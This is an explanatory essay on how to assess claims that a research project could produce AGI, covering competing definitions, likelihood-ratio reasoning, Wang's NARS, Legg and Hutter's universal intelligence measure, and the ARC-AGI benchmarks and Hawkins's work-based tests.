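# How to judge whether a research project could produce AGI when no agreed AGI exists to compare it with

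## What a claim of AGI potential says and why it is hard to check

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the whole range of thinking tasks, though exact definitions differ in ways that matter. People usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, which handles one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. It could not apply its skill to other problems without substantial reprogramming, as Adams, Arel and colleagues point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012).

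The term AGI goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori et al., *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). It was first taken up by a small and unfashionable group of researchers. It has since influenced where trillions of dollars are invested (Musser, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, 2026). Research teams and companies now claim that their own design, plan or people will lead to AGI. Funders, governments and the public have to judge these claims without an agreed example of AGI to compare a candidate with.

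### Three claims that people run together

Someone who announces progress toward AGI may mean that AGI already exists, that it will arrive by a certain date whoever builds it, or that a given design, project or team is likely to produce it. The last of these is a claim of AGI potential.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A dated forecast can come true through a rival's work while the forecaster's own project fails. A project can have the right design and run out of money. If one laboratory did build AGI, a competitor with a different design would be no closer to showing that its own approach works. Announcements tend to present a high test score as a reason to trust the design, and trust in the design as a reason to name a year, but each of those steps needs its own argument.

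OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. To apply the clause, someone would have to estimate how likely another team's unfinished project is to succeed. The charter gives no method for doing so and leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

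### What a checkable claim has to state

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) separates forecasts that name a date from what it calls plans. A plan is a conditional prediction that if someone carries out certain steps, they will reach a certain goal. A claim of AGI potential has the same form: if a given team builds a given system with given resources, the result will be AGI.

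A claim that a project could produce AGI if it had enough resources is hard to refute. A team that asks for a billion dollars and gets fifty million can keep saying that the full sum would have been enough, whatever the project produces. So before anyone can check the claim, the claimant has to specify the system, the resources, the date and the test.

It is not obvious what counts as the system, because a modern AI model runs inside a harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. Burnell and colleagues favour evaluating the model and harness together, though they concede that this is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The harness can make a large difference. On a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, one model's best score was 62.7% with a minimal harness and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning,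 according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A claimant should say how far the design may change before it counts as a different project. If a laboratory drops its central idea halfway and then succeeds, the original claim was arguably false.

A claim of AGI potential needs to state a limit on resources, because otherwise a supporter can answer every failure by asking for more computing power or data. It also needs a date, or the supporter can always say the project needs more time.

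The test causes the most difficulty. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. To settle a dispute, a definition needs a result that competent judges would agree on, a range of subjects fixed in advance, and a named standard or comparison group. It must also state whether the system has to set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts, and its threshold must not change once the scores are in.

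The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, shows how a serious plan can still be hard to check. It was clear about resources and timing, with ten people working for two months that summer. But it named no particular system, and its test was a "significant advance" on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues class the proposal as a plan and judge its predictions very wrong. A defender could reply that the summer did bring some advance on at least one of those problems, and the proposal's wording is too vague to settle the disagreement.

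### Two definitions and one imagined system

OpenAI defines AGI by performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes tests of machine intelligence, defines it by how well a system learns. Under its definition, a system is AGI if it can learn any skill that a person can learn, and do so "as efficiently as a human can."

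Suppose a company spends years collecting records of work in most paid occupations and trains a system on all of them. Without supervision, the system drafts contracts, reads medical scans, keeps accounts and writes software better than the people who do these jobs. Then someone asks it to learn a new trade that has its own rules and no past records to train on. The system needs a million worked examples to learn what an apprentice would pick up in a few weeks.

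This system is AGI by OpenAI's definition but not by ARC Prize's. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* argues that unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill, which hides how poorly a system may generalise to problems its makers did not foresee.

The word "most" leaves room for the imagined system, though one can fairly object that a great deal of paid work consists of learning on the job, and that a system this slow to learn would never outperform people at it. The charter also does not say whether to count occupations by number or by value, or how good the work must be. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, observes that a contract that depends on AGI needs something more concrete than the charter's wording. He cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had settled on a figure of about $100 billion in profits.

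The two definitions also lead to different judgments of the company's progress before it has finished. Each new archive of records brings it closer to AGI under OpenAI's definition, but may bring it no closer under ARC Prize's. Two judges could therefore agree on every fact about the project and still disagree about whether it is on a path to AGI.

### What is missing

AGI has no agreed reference system, meaning a working example that a project can be compared with. A firm that makes a generic medicine does have one, because it can compare its tablet with the original. Some people now hold that AGI exists, among them NVIDIA's chief executive and OpenAI's president, who said so in September 2026. But a system can serve as a common reference only if the people who need one accept it.

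AGI also has no agreed definition or test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists proposals from Turing's imitation game onward and finds no generally accepted empirical test among them. Forecasts can differ by decades depending on the definition used. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Agreeing on a definition would not end the argument, because Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

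Finally, nobody knows a series of steps that leads to AGI. An inspector can say that a bridge is half built because engineers have finished many bridges and know what remains. When Adams and colleagues met in 2009 to draw up a roadmap for AGI, they found they had neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed destination. They decided to follow human mental development from birth to adulthood and placed test scenarios along it as milestones, but drew no specific routes between them. They also repeated earlier researchers' warning that a design that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest, which is one reason partial progress is hard to measure.

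The missing steps might call for hard work or for new ideas, which Armstrong and colleagues call grind and insight. Project managers can often estimate grind quite well, but insight is much harder to schedule. Anyone who promises AGI on a given budget is therefore assuming, often without saying so, that grind will be enough.

### What the human mind offers as a reference

The human mind, which ARC Prize calls "our only existence proof of general intelligence," is a partial substitute for the missing example. Its existence proves that a physical thing can have general intelligence, so the goal is not incoherent, but it doesn't prove that any particular computer design will get there or show what resources that would take.

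The human mind also provides a standard for comparison. Burnell and colleagues propose testing AI systems on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile shows where a system falls relative to people on each faculty. Because the method measures only what a system accomplishes, it can apply to a machine that works nothing like a brain. Such a profile is sensible evidence for assessing a claim that AGI already exists.

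It is much less useful for judging a half-built system. We expect a child who reasons like a six-year-old to develop an adult mind because countless other children have. No program has yet gone from a six-year-old's level to AGI, so one that passes a six-year-old's test may be a third of the way there, or it may have gone as far as its design allows.

*The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) similarly distinguishes how well a system solves problems at time t, S(t), from the rate at which that ability grows, S′(t). People start life with roughly similar abilities, so a person's high S(t) is a fair guide to a high S′(t). But computer systems can start at any level of ability. A program with an excellent score may learn nothing, and we cannot tell from its score alone whether it learns.

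Wang concludes that no common comparison, milestone or benchmark is meaningful between systems built on very different ideas of intelligence. This seems too strong for finished systems, because an employer can compare the output of two workers without a theory of how either one thinks. Wang's conclusion is harder to reject for unfinished systems with different designs.

### How much a promising sign is worth

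Most evidence that a project has AGI potential consists of promising signs, such as a striking demonstration or a famous recruit. A sign's weight depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if the project has that potential than if it doesn't.

Suppose that 1 project in 100 is on a path to AGI. Suppose that 90% of the projects on such a path show a certain sign, and that 30% of all other projects show it too. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Now take 1,000 projects. Ten are on a path, and nine of those show the sign. The other 990 are not, and 297 of them show it anyway. So 306 projects show the sign and nine of them are on a path to AGI:

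9 / (9 + 297) ≈ 2.9%

The sign has roughly tripled the chance, but the project is still very probably not on a path to AGI. The 30% matters just as much as the 90%. To reach even odds from this starting point, a sign would need a ratio of 99, which means that fewer than 1% of the other projects could show it. Four independent signs, each with a ratio of 3, would bring the chance to 45%. Signs from a single project are seldom independent, because a good demonstration attracts money, and the money attracts well-known people.

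All of these numbers are invented, and nobody can yet replace them with measured ones. To estimate the 90%, one would need to count how many of the projects that led to AGI showed the sign early on, but there is no agreed set of such projects. Even someone who accepts a 2026 system as AGI has only one success, or a few closely related ones, which is too few to estimate a percentage. The 30% is also hard to estimate, even though many AI projects have stopped short of AGI. Some of them may have had a sound design and too little computing power, and to identify those, one would already have to know which paths lead to AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe the same gap in forecasting, where the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate new ones against.

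Even without any successes to study, there is a limit to how strongly a sign can count as evidence that a project is on a path to AGI. If 30% of the projects that are not on such a path show the sign, its likelihood ratio is at most about 3.3, even if every project that is on one shows it. Anyone who presents a sign as strong evidence therefore has to argue that it is rare among projects that are not on a path to AGI.

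People look for such signs in five main ways. They can judge the design against a theory of intelligence, which *The Evaluation of AGI Systems* (Wang, 2010) proposes combining with comparison to human intelligence. They can use unfamiliar puzzles or real work to test what the project has built so far. They can measure how results grow with time and resources, and extrapolate the trend. They can examine the plan, the team and the money. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) calls for better measures of how close AGI research is to the point where a massive, concentrated effort could finish it. They can also judge the project by how earlier projects with similar promises turned out.

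## Judging the design against a theory of intelligence

Engineers can reject a perpetual-motion machine from the drawings alone because thermodynamics rules it out. People who judge an AGI project by its design hope to use a theory of intelligence in the same way. If they knew what intelligence consists of, and what a system needs in order to have it, they could assess a plan years before there was anything to test.

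This approach suits claims about potential, which concern tasks the system has not met and abilities it does not yet have. To judge such claims from results on tasks that somebody chose, a judge needs some account of why the system succeeded. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has made the fullest case for starting from such an account. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the definition of intelligence researchers adopt as their target usually determines what their approach can and cannot achieve. If they base different design decisions on incompatible definitions, no technical fix will make the project succeed. A careful reader of the design documents might notice the conflict while test scores were still rising.

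### Five meanings of AI

Everyone who builds AI copies something from the human mind and leaves the rest out. Wang sorts projects by what they copy.

| Meaning | Standard of success | A project that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The system's internal states change as a brain's do | Blue Brain, a simulation of brain tissue |
| Behaviour | People cannot tell its conduct from a person's | Chatbots entered for the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's imitation game |
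| Capability | It solves hard problems that people solve | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program |
| Function | It has faculties such as memory, planning and learning | Soar, a framework that joins several faculties in one system |
| Principle | It draws on its whole experience by the same general rule as a mind, usually some form of rationality | NARS, Wang's own reasoning system |

The last three are easy to confuse. Under capability, a judge compares single answers to single problems. Under function, the judge compares procedures, such as how a person and a machine each turn a planning problem into a plan. Under principle, the comparison covers everything the system has ever experienced and everything it does as a result. The boundaries are not sharp. For example, Wang cites the work of the psychologist Allen Newell, which led to Soar, under both behaviour and function.

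Each meaning of intelligence has a problem. Copying the brain may impose needless constraints, like requiring an aircraft to fly as a bird does. Copying behaviour can also reproduce human traits that intelligence doesn't need, and Legg and Hutter (2007) complain in *Universal Intelligence* that the most successful Loebner Prize entrants concentrated on faking human fallibility. Defining intelligence by capability leaves open which problems require it. If they are the problems that only people can solve, a problem stops counting once a machine solves it. Specialists who study one function at a time tend to define it using assumptions that conflict with those used for other functions. Many researchers also doubt that anything as varied as intelligence has a single principle behind it.

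The definitions now in use fit this scheme fairly well. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so its definition belongs under capability. The ten-faculty profile that Burnell and colleagues propose is closer to function.

### Why Wang refuses a single ranking

Suppose one team simulates a human brain faithfully, but at a thousandth of its natural speed, and another writes a program that does accounts flawlessly. The first team has nearly finished by the standard of structure and the second has not begun, but the accounting program is far ahead by the standard of capability. To rank the two on one scale, a judge would have to decide how much likeness to a brain is worth in useful work, and neither project provides a basis for deciding. This is why Wang rejects common benchmarks for projects with different aims.

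Many researchers think that the different approaches will eventually converge, so that a perfect brain simulation would also reproduce human behaviour and skill. Wang disagrees, because human behaviour also depends on having a human body and a human life. The aims also require different design decisions, and no single system can satisfy all of them equally. Wang accepts comparing how well two systems do a particular job, but regards this as comparing their skill.

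Wang's argument suggests that a funder with one grant to give should choose an aim first and then compare the projects that share it. A team with poor results under that aim could then claim that it had been pursuing a different one. Wang's rule that a project may have several aims but must treat one as primary helps prevent this if the team has to name its primary aim in advance.

### Skill now and the rate of gaining it

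Wang thinks that even when judges compare projects with the same aim, they usually measure a system's current skill, S(t), although its rate of growth, S′(t), is the better guide to intelligence. An ordinary program has a constant S(t), so its S′(t) is zero. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off, so its S′(t) starts above zero and then falls towards it. Wang wants a system that keeps learning at a roughly steady rate for as long as it runs. This view overlaps with François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

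Take two invented systems, Ledger and Sprout, that both score 60 on the same test today. Ledger's makers wrote in all its skills by hand. It scored 60 a year ago as well, and it cannot learn. Sprout scored 24 a year ago and has learned the rest from experience. Their average gains per month are:

Ledger: (60 − 60) / 12 = 0

Sprout: (60 − 24) / 12 = 3

Nobody who sees only today's result can tell Ledger and Sprout apart. If both rates hold for another year, Ledger will still score 60 and Sprout will score 96.

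These rates may not hold, however. If Sprout had already reached 58 six months ago, its gain has dropped from nearly 6 points a month to about a third of a point, and it is probably levelling off. Even two dated scores can mislead, so it is worth asking whether anything in Sprout's design will make it stop learning. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues object that most proposed tests of intelligence measure a system at only one moment. They would also record how much new knowledge a system needs for each gain, since what it already knows affects how fast it learns, just as a child who recognises letters has a head start in learning to read.

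Wang supports the distinction with the original intelligence quotient, which divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age, so that a ten-year-old who performed like a twelve-year-old scored 120. This example is weaker support than it looks because, as Legg and Hutter note, psychologists have since discredited the idea of mental age and now score people against a population. But the point about computers does not depend on the history of IQ.

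A bigger difficulty is that a project can improve at a different rate from the systems it builds. A company could release a series of models that learn nothing after release, yet each could be much better than the last because the staff apply what they have learned. Wang would not call the later models more intelligent on that basis, but a funder who only wants a capable system in five years might not care about the distinction.

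### NARS, a design derived from a definition

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system that does this has limited memory and speed, and must answer while the answer is still useful and accept tasks that nobody foresaw. NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) is Wang's attempt to build such a system.

Because NARS has no ready procedure for an unforeseen task, Wang gave it general rules of inference, which it combines afresh for each problem. Any of its beliefs could later prove false, so it attaches to each a measure of the evidence so far and revises that measure as more comes in. It also lacks the time to follow every line of thought to the end, so it divides its time among tasks by priority. Attention and forgetting both result from this division, and Wang did not have to program them separately. NARS may answer the same question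 differently the second time because its beliefs and priorities have changed in between.

An outsider can trace each of these features back to an assumption, but the results show that this does little to guarantee general intelligence. Wang described version 2.2 of NARS in 1993, and *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists a 2025 second edition of the book on its logic. The applications listed include a driver collision warning in a NASA project and the detection of anomalies in smart cities with Cisco, where NARS worked alongside other techniques. These are respectable uses, but none comes close to matching people across the whole range of thinking tasks.

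The method can also be too hard on a design. In 2019, Wang judged that deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, was not easily applicable where data arrive piece by piece and the system has more to learn than one fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. The systems that some people now call AGI rely on deep learning. Wang could answer that those people have capability in mind, which is a different aim from adaptation. That answer is consistent, but a funder who turned down deep learning on theoretical grounds would still have missed the chance to fund work toward those systems.

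### A formal attempt at a neutral standard

Legg and Hutter tried to find a measure that would apply to any agent, whatever its makers believed. They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, an environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and keeps the coins if it is right. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one head, but if the coins are biased, a good learner will notice and change its guess.

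The formula adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, understood as a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, a rule that fixes the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
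- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Σ means that one multiplies weight by reward for each environment and adds up the results.

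The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits those four numbers and produces 58 next. They want their measure to favour agents that, on average, make the simpler guess.

A theory of intelligence should rank designs before anyone has run them, and the measure does this for simple designs. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that remembers only its last observation, the action that followed and the resulting reward. In an environment that rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time, this agent misses the pattern. An agent with a longer memory finds it and can also exploit every regularity that the first agent could, so it should generally score higher. Deep Blue ranks below both because it is a narrow system.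 Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

The ranking also depends on the language used to write the descriptions. Suppose there are only two environments, the first weighted 1/2 and the second 1/8. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first and 0 in the second, while Agent B scores 0.6 and 0.9.

A: 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.45

B: 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41

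A is slightly ahead. Now suppose that someone writes the descriptions in another programming language, in which the second environment has the short program and the first has the long one. The weights swap places:

A: 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0 ≈ 0.11

B: 1/8 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53

B now leads by a wide margin, though neither agent has changed. Switching languages provably changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed number of bits. But that length is in the exponent of each environment's weight, and in this example a change of two bits per environment was enough to reverse the order.

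Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem in 2007. They suggested using only simple languages and expected the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent machines. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that it can matter a great deal, even for AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the original measure. Leike and Hutter constructed weightings dominated by an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They showed that suitable changes to the weights can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and the score of any policy that a computer can carry out arbitrarily close to the maximum, and they called the measure "entirely subjective."

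It is hard to say what makes a language natural, so it is hard to dismiss such a language as too contrived for anyone to choose. One proposal is to accept only languages that a short program can translate into some standard language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone then has to choose the standard.

The weights also favour simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, so an agent could get most of its score in environments far simpler than a hospital or a law firm. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but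 rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

No one can compute the score exactly, either. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general method for telling which of those would eventually produce the right output and which would run forever. A practical test has to sample a limited number of environments and estimate their complexity. Legg and Veness attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and warned that it is not straightforward.

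Wang objects that the measure ignores resources. An agent that tries every possibility and picks the best can score very well, but most people would not call that intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that we do not normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. In their view, a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They may be right about what "intelligence" means, but Wang has the better standard for judging a project, since a design that needs unlimited computing power can never be built.

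### Whether the theory only restates the judge's preferences

People trust thermodynamics because they have built engines and measured them. No theory of general intelligence has a similar record, because nobody has used one to build a system that is generally accepted as intelligent. A judge who reports that a design agrees with the right theory may therefore have found only that it agrees with their own opinions about intelligence.

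Wang chooses among definitions of intelligence using four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research and simple. Researchers mostly agree that these requirements matter, but each decides subjectively how much weight to give them. Wang also expects most people to doubt definitions based on a principle until a system built on one is widely acknowledged as intelligent. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, also started from Carnap, proposed another definition, and described the field as still lacking consensus.

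Some evidence supports the theory. NARS reproduces several well-known human biases and fallacies, which Wang explains as the unavoidable result of reasoning with too little knowledge and time. Accounting for people's mistakes as well as their successes counts in a theory's favour. But a machine could make the same mistakes as people and still have a much narrower range of abilities.

Wang answers the objection by arguing that testers also have a theory of intelligence. Researchers who consider defining intelligence a waste of time still reveal a definition through the goals, methods and tests they choose. For example, someone who averages a chess score with a translation score treats the two as equally important, usually without giving a reason.

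This reply rightly shows that tests are not neutral, but it does not make the two methods equally reliable. A team can fail in public a test it chose and expected to pass, whereas people who compare a design with their favourite theory seldom get such a surprise. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published response to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly because we use the word "intelligence" that way when we talk about animals and human experts. The two sides differ little, since Wang's 2010 proposal already made room for both methods. Wang also accepts that every test contributes some evidence, though none can settle the matter alone.

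### What an outsider can check

An outsider who accepts no theory of intelligence can still check whether a project has stated its assumptions, including what the system will know at the start, what kind of world it will face and how much computing power it will have. AIXI and NARS both state their assumptions clearly, although they assume opposite things. AIXI openly assumes unlimited computing power, so readers can see that it isn't a plan for a system someone could build. Wang (2012), in *Theories of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a theory should be correct, concrete and compact. A careful reader can form a view on whether a project's theory is concrete and compact from its documents, but judging whether it is correct requires a working system.

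The next criterion is whether a team applies its theory consistently. A team may say it is modelling the brain, then drop a brain-like component whenever a replacement raises its test scores. Each decision may be sensible, but the team is now judging its design by two standards, likeness to the brain and test scores, and likeness to the brain is no longer a reason to expect success.

The most revealing check is whether the design follows from the assumptions. For each major part of the system, one can ask which assumption makes it necessary, and whether a rival who assumed the opposite would have built it differently. This requires examining the inside of the system, which Bieger and colleagues call white-box testing, and is impossible when a company publishes only its scores. For example, a laboratory's founding paper might define intelligence as lifelong learning, while its product stops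 learning on the day of release. The product may sell well and do useful work, but that wouldn't be evidence for the paper's theory, nor would the theory give any reason to expect the next product to be AGI.

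## Judging by tests: unfamiliar puzzles and real work

A judge can test a system without seeing inside it by giving it a problem and watching what it does. This does not require agreement about what intelligence is, and the team risks failing in public.

The test problem has to be one that the system could not have prepared for. If a company trains a model on thirty years of bar exams and the model passes this year's exam, the result is weak evidence of AGI, because a narrow system might well have passed too. Preparation is the main way a narrow system can look general. Far fewer narrow systems should succeed without it, so success is stronger evidence.

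Testers who accept this reasoning choose different problems. The AI researcher François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, use abstract puzzles that require almost no knowledge. John Hawkins, a data scientist in Sydney, prefers tasks from real work, with the answers kept out of the training data.

### Chollet's definition and the grid puzzles

ARC Prize's definition of AGI builds on Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) adds that an AGI must solve novel problems that nobody designed or trained it to solve. To compare how efficiently two systems learn, a tester has to control what they know at the start and how much practice they get.

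Chollet designed the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to control both. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the second. In an invented example, the first grid contains several shapes, and the rule is to keep only the shape with a hole in it and turn it blue. Most people would see this rule quickly without having been taught it.

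The puzzles require only knowledge that nearly all children have by about age four, such as what an object is and what it means for one thing to be inside another. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Computers did badly for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition reached roughly 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger did not help much. Scores rose when systems began to adapt during the test, by training on each puzzle's examples or by working through long chains of reasoning. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark of its time to show precisely when this kind of reasoning arrived.

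ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning or several rules at once. People take an average of about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. OpenAI's o3 model solved 53% of the first version's semi-private puzzles at its medium setting but no more than 3% of the second's, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By the end of that year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31% on the second version, and 54% with a harness that repeatedly revised its answers.

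### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

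The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The score depends on how many actions the system takes. For each level, testers divide the human number of actions by the system's number and square the result, so a system that needs twice as many actions as people do gets 25% of the credit. Later levels also count for more. Suppose that a system completes three levels of a five-level game. It needs as many actions as people on the first level, twice as many on the second and four times as many on the third. The levels have weights from 1 to 5, so its score for the game is:

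(1 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/16) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ≈ 11%

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that computation between actions doesn't count against a system's score. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game the system needs, and a system can get full marks while using an enormous amount of computing power. The Foundation reports the cost of each run separately.

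To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. They had one attempt at each game and did not know the study was related to AI. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. When the test was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among frontier models, at 0.5%. Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models scored between 0.1% and 0.4%.

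The ARC Prize Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one, usually out of about ten who tried. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which total 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played one game solved it, but only two of fourteen solved another. The median for a level also excludes everyone who failed to complete it. A system that matches the baseline on every level therefore does considerably better than a typical member of the public.

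### Who gets to see the questions

Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest and show what the test is like. The Foundation uses 55 semi-private games to score commercial models. These models run on their developers' computers, so the games must be sent there, with a small risk of leaking into later training. The Foundation uses another 55 private games for its competition and shares them with only a few partners.

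The Foundation refuses to treat public scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. To show how weak that evidence is, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. A funder who saw only the first result would badly overestimate how widely the harness worked.

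Companies have a reason to publish flattering scores. ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* mentions startups that use ARC-AGI results to raise money, and warns that self-reported scores are often based on different questions and prompts. Under the Verified programme, the Foundation certifies only results from its own tests on hidden questions, and a panel of outside academics audits its procedure. The panel is also useful because the Foundation tests models from frontier laboratories and receives donations from five AI laboratories. The Foundation says that donations don't affect scores.

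### Hawkins's tests of competent work

Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, argues that using puzzles to test for AGI repeats an old mistake. Researchers choose a task that seems to require intelligence, such as chess or conversation, then stop treating it as evidence of intelligence once a plainly narrow machine can do it. Hawkins expects the same to happen with abstract puzzles. He would rather test whether a system can do a job reliably when the cases differ from those in its training. He adapts three methods that data scientists in banks and insurance companies already use to check this.

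In the out-of-time test, developers train a system only on material that predates a discovery, then ask it to make that discovery. Hawkins's example is the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin. The system would receive the earlier research that the paper drew on and would have to produce an equivalent solution. Hawkins chose this paper because its author could solve an open problem by combining other people's work, without a laboratory. The date limit applies to every stage of training, so a system that succeeds cannot have memorised the answer.

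In the language-group test, developers might remove everything about soil chemistry from a system's Portuguese training text but leave it in the other languages. The system then has to write a Portuguese textbook on soil chemistry. This shows whether it can explain in Portuguese what it learned only in other languages.

In the uncertainty test, the system processes documents in a simulated office according to a rule book. The rules conflict in a small number of cases. A competent clerk would then ask for more information or refer the case to a manager, and the test shows whether the system does the same or makes an unjustified decision.

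Hawkins would run such tests at three levels of agency, meaning how much of the task the system must work out for itself. At the low level, the tester names the problem and describes what a solution should include. At the medium level, the tester names only the type of problem. At the high level, the tester names a general field, and the system must find a problem and solve it. In the office test, the low-agency instructions identify the rules that may conflict and explain how to handle the conflict. The high-agency instructions are only to follow the job manual. ARC-AGI-3 also requires a good deal of agency, since the system is told only that it is playing a game and should win.

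Hawkins's approach builds on the employment test, which Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005. To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do. His lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and housekeeping cleaner among the sample jobs. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as harder than one in which a robot earns a university degree. Hawkins narrows the employment test to work that people do entirely on computers.

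The employment test doesn't prevent developers from preparing a system for specific jobs. A company could build a separate program for each occupation, and the fraction of jobs that machines can do would rise even if none of the programs could learn a new job. Hawkins tries to prevent this kind of preparation by restricting training data.

### What each school says against the other

Hawkins is right that developers can train for puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, solve them and check the solutions, then train the model on the reasoning that worked and repeat the process. After millions of such puzzles, the test's hidden puzzles are no longer very new to the model, even if nobody has leaked them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. When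 the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. The model's reasoning still included references to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers.

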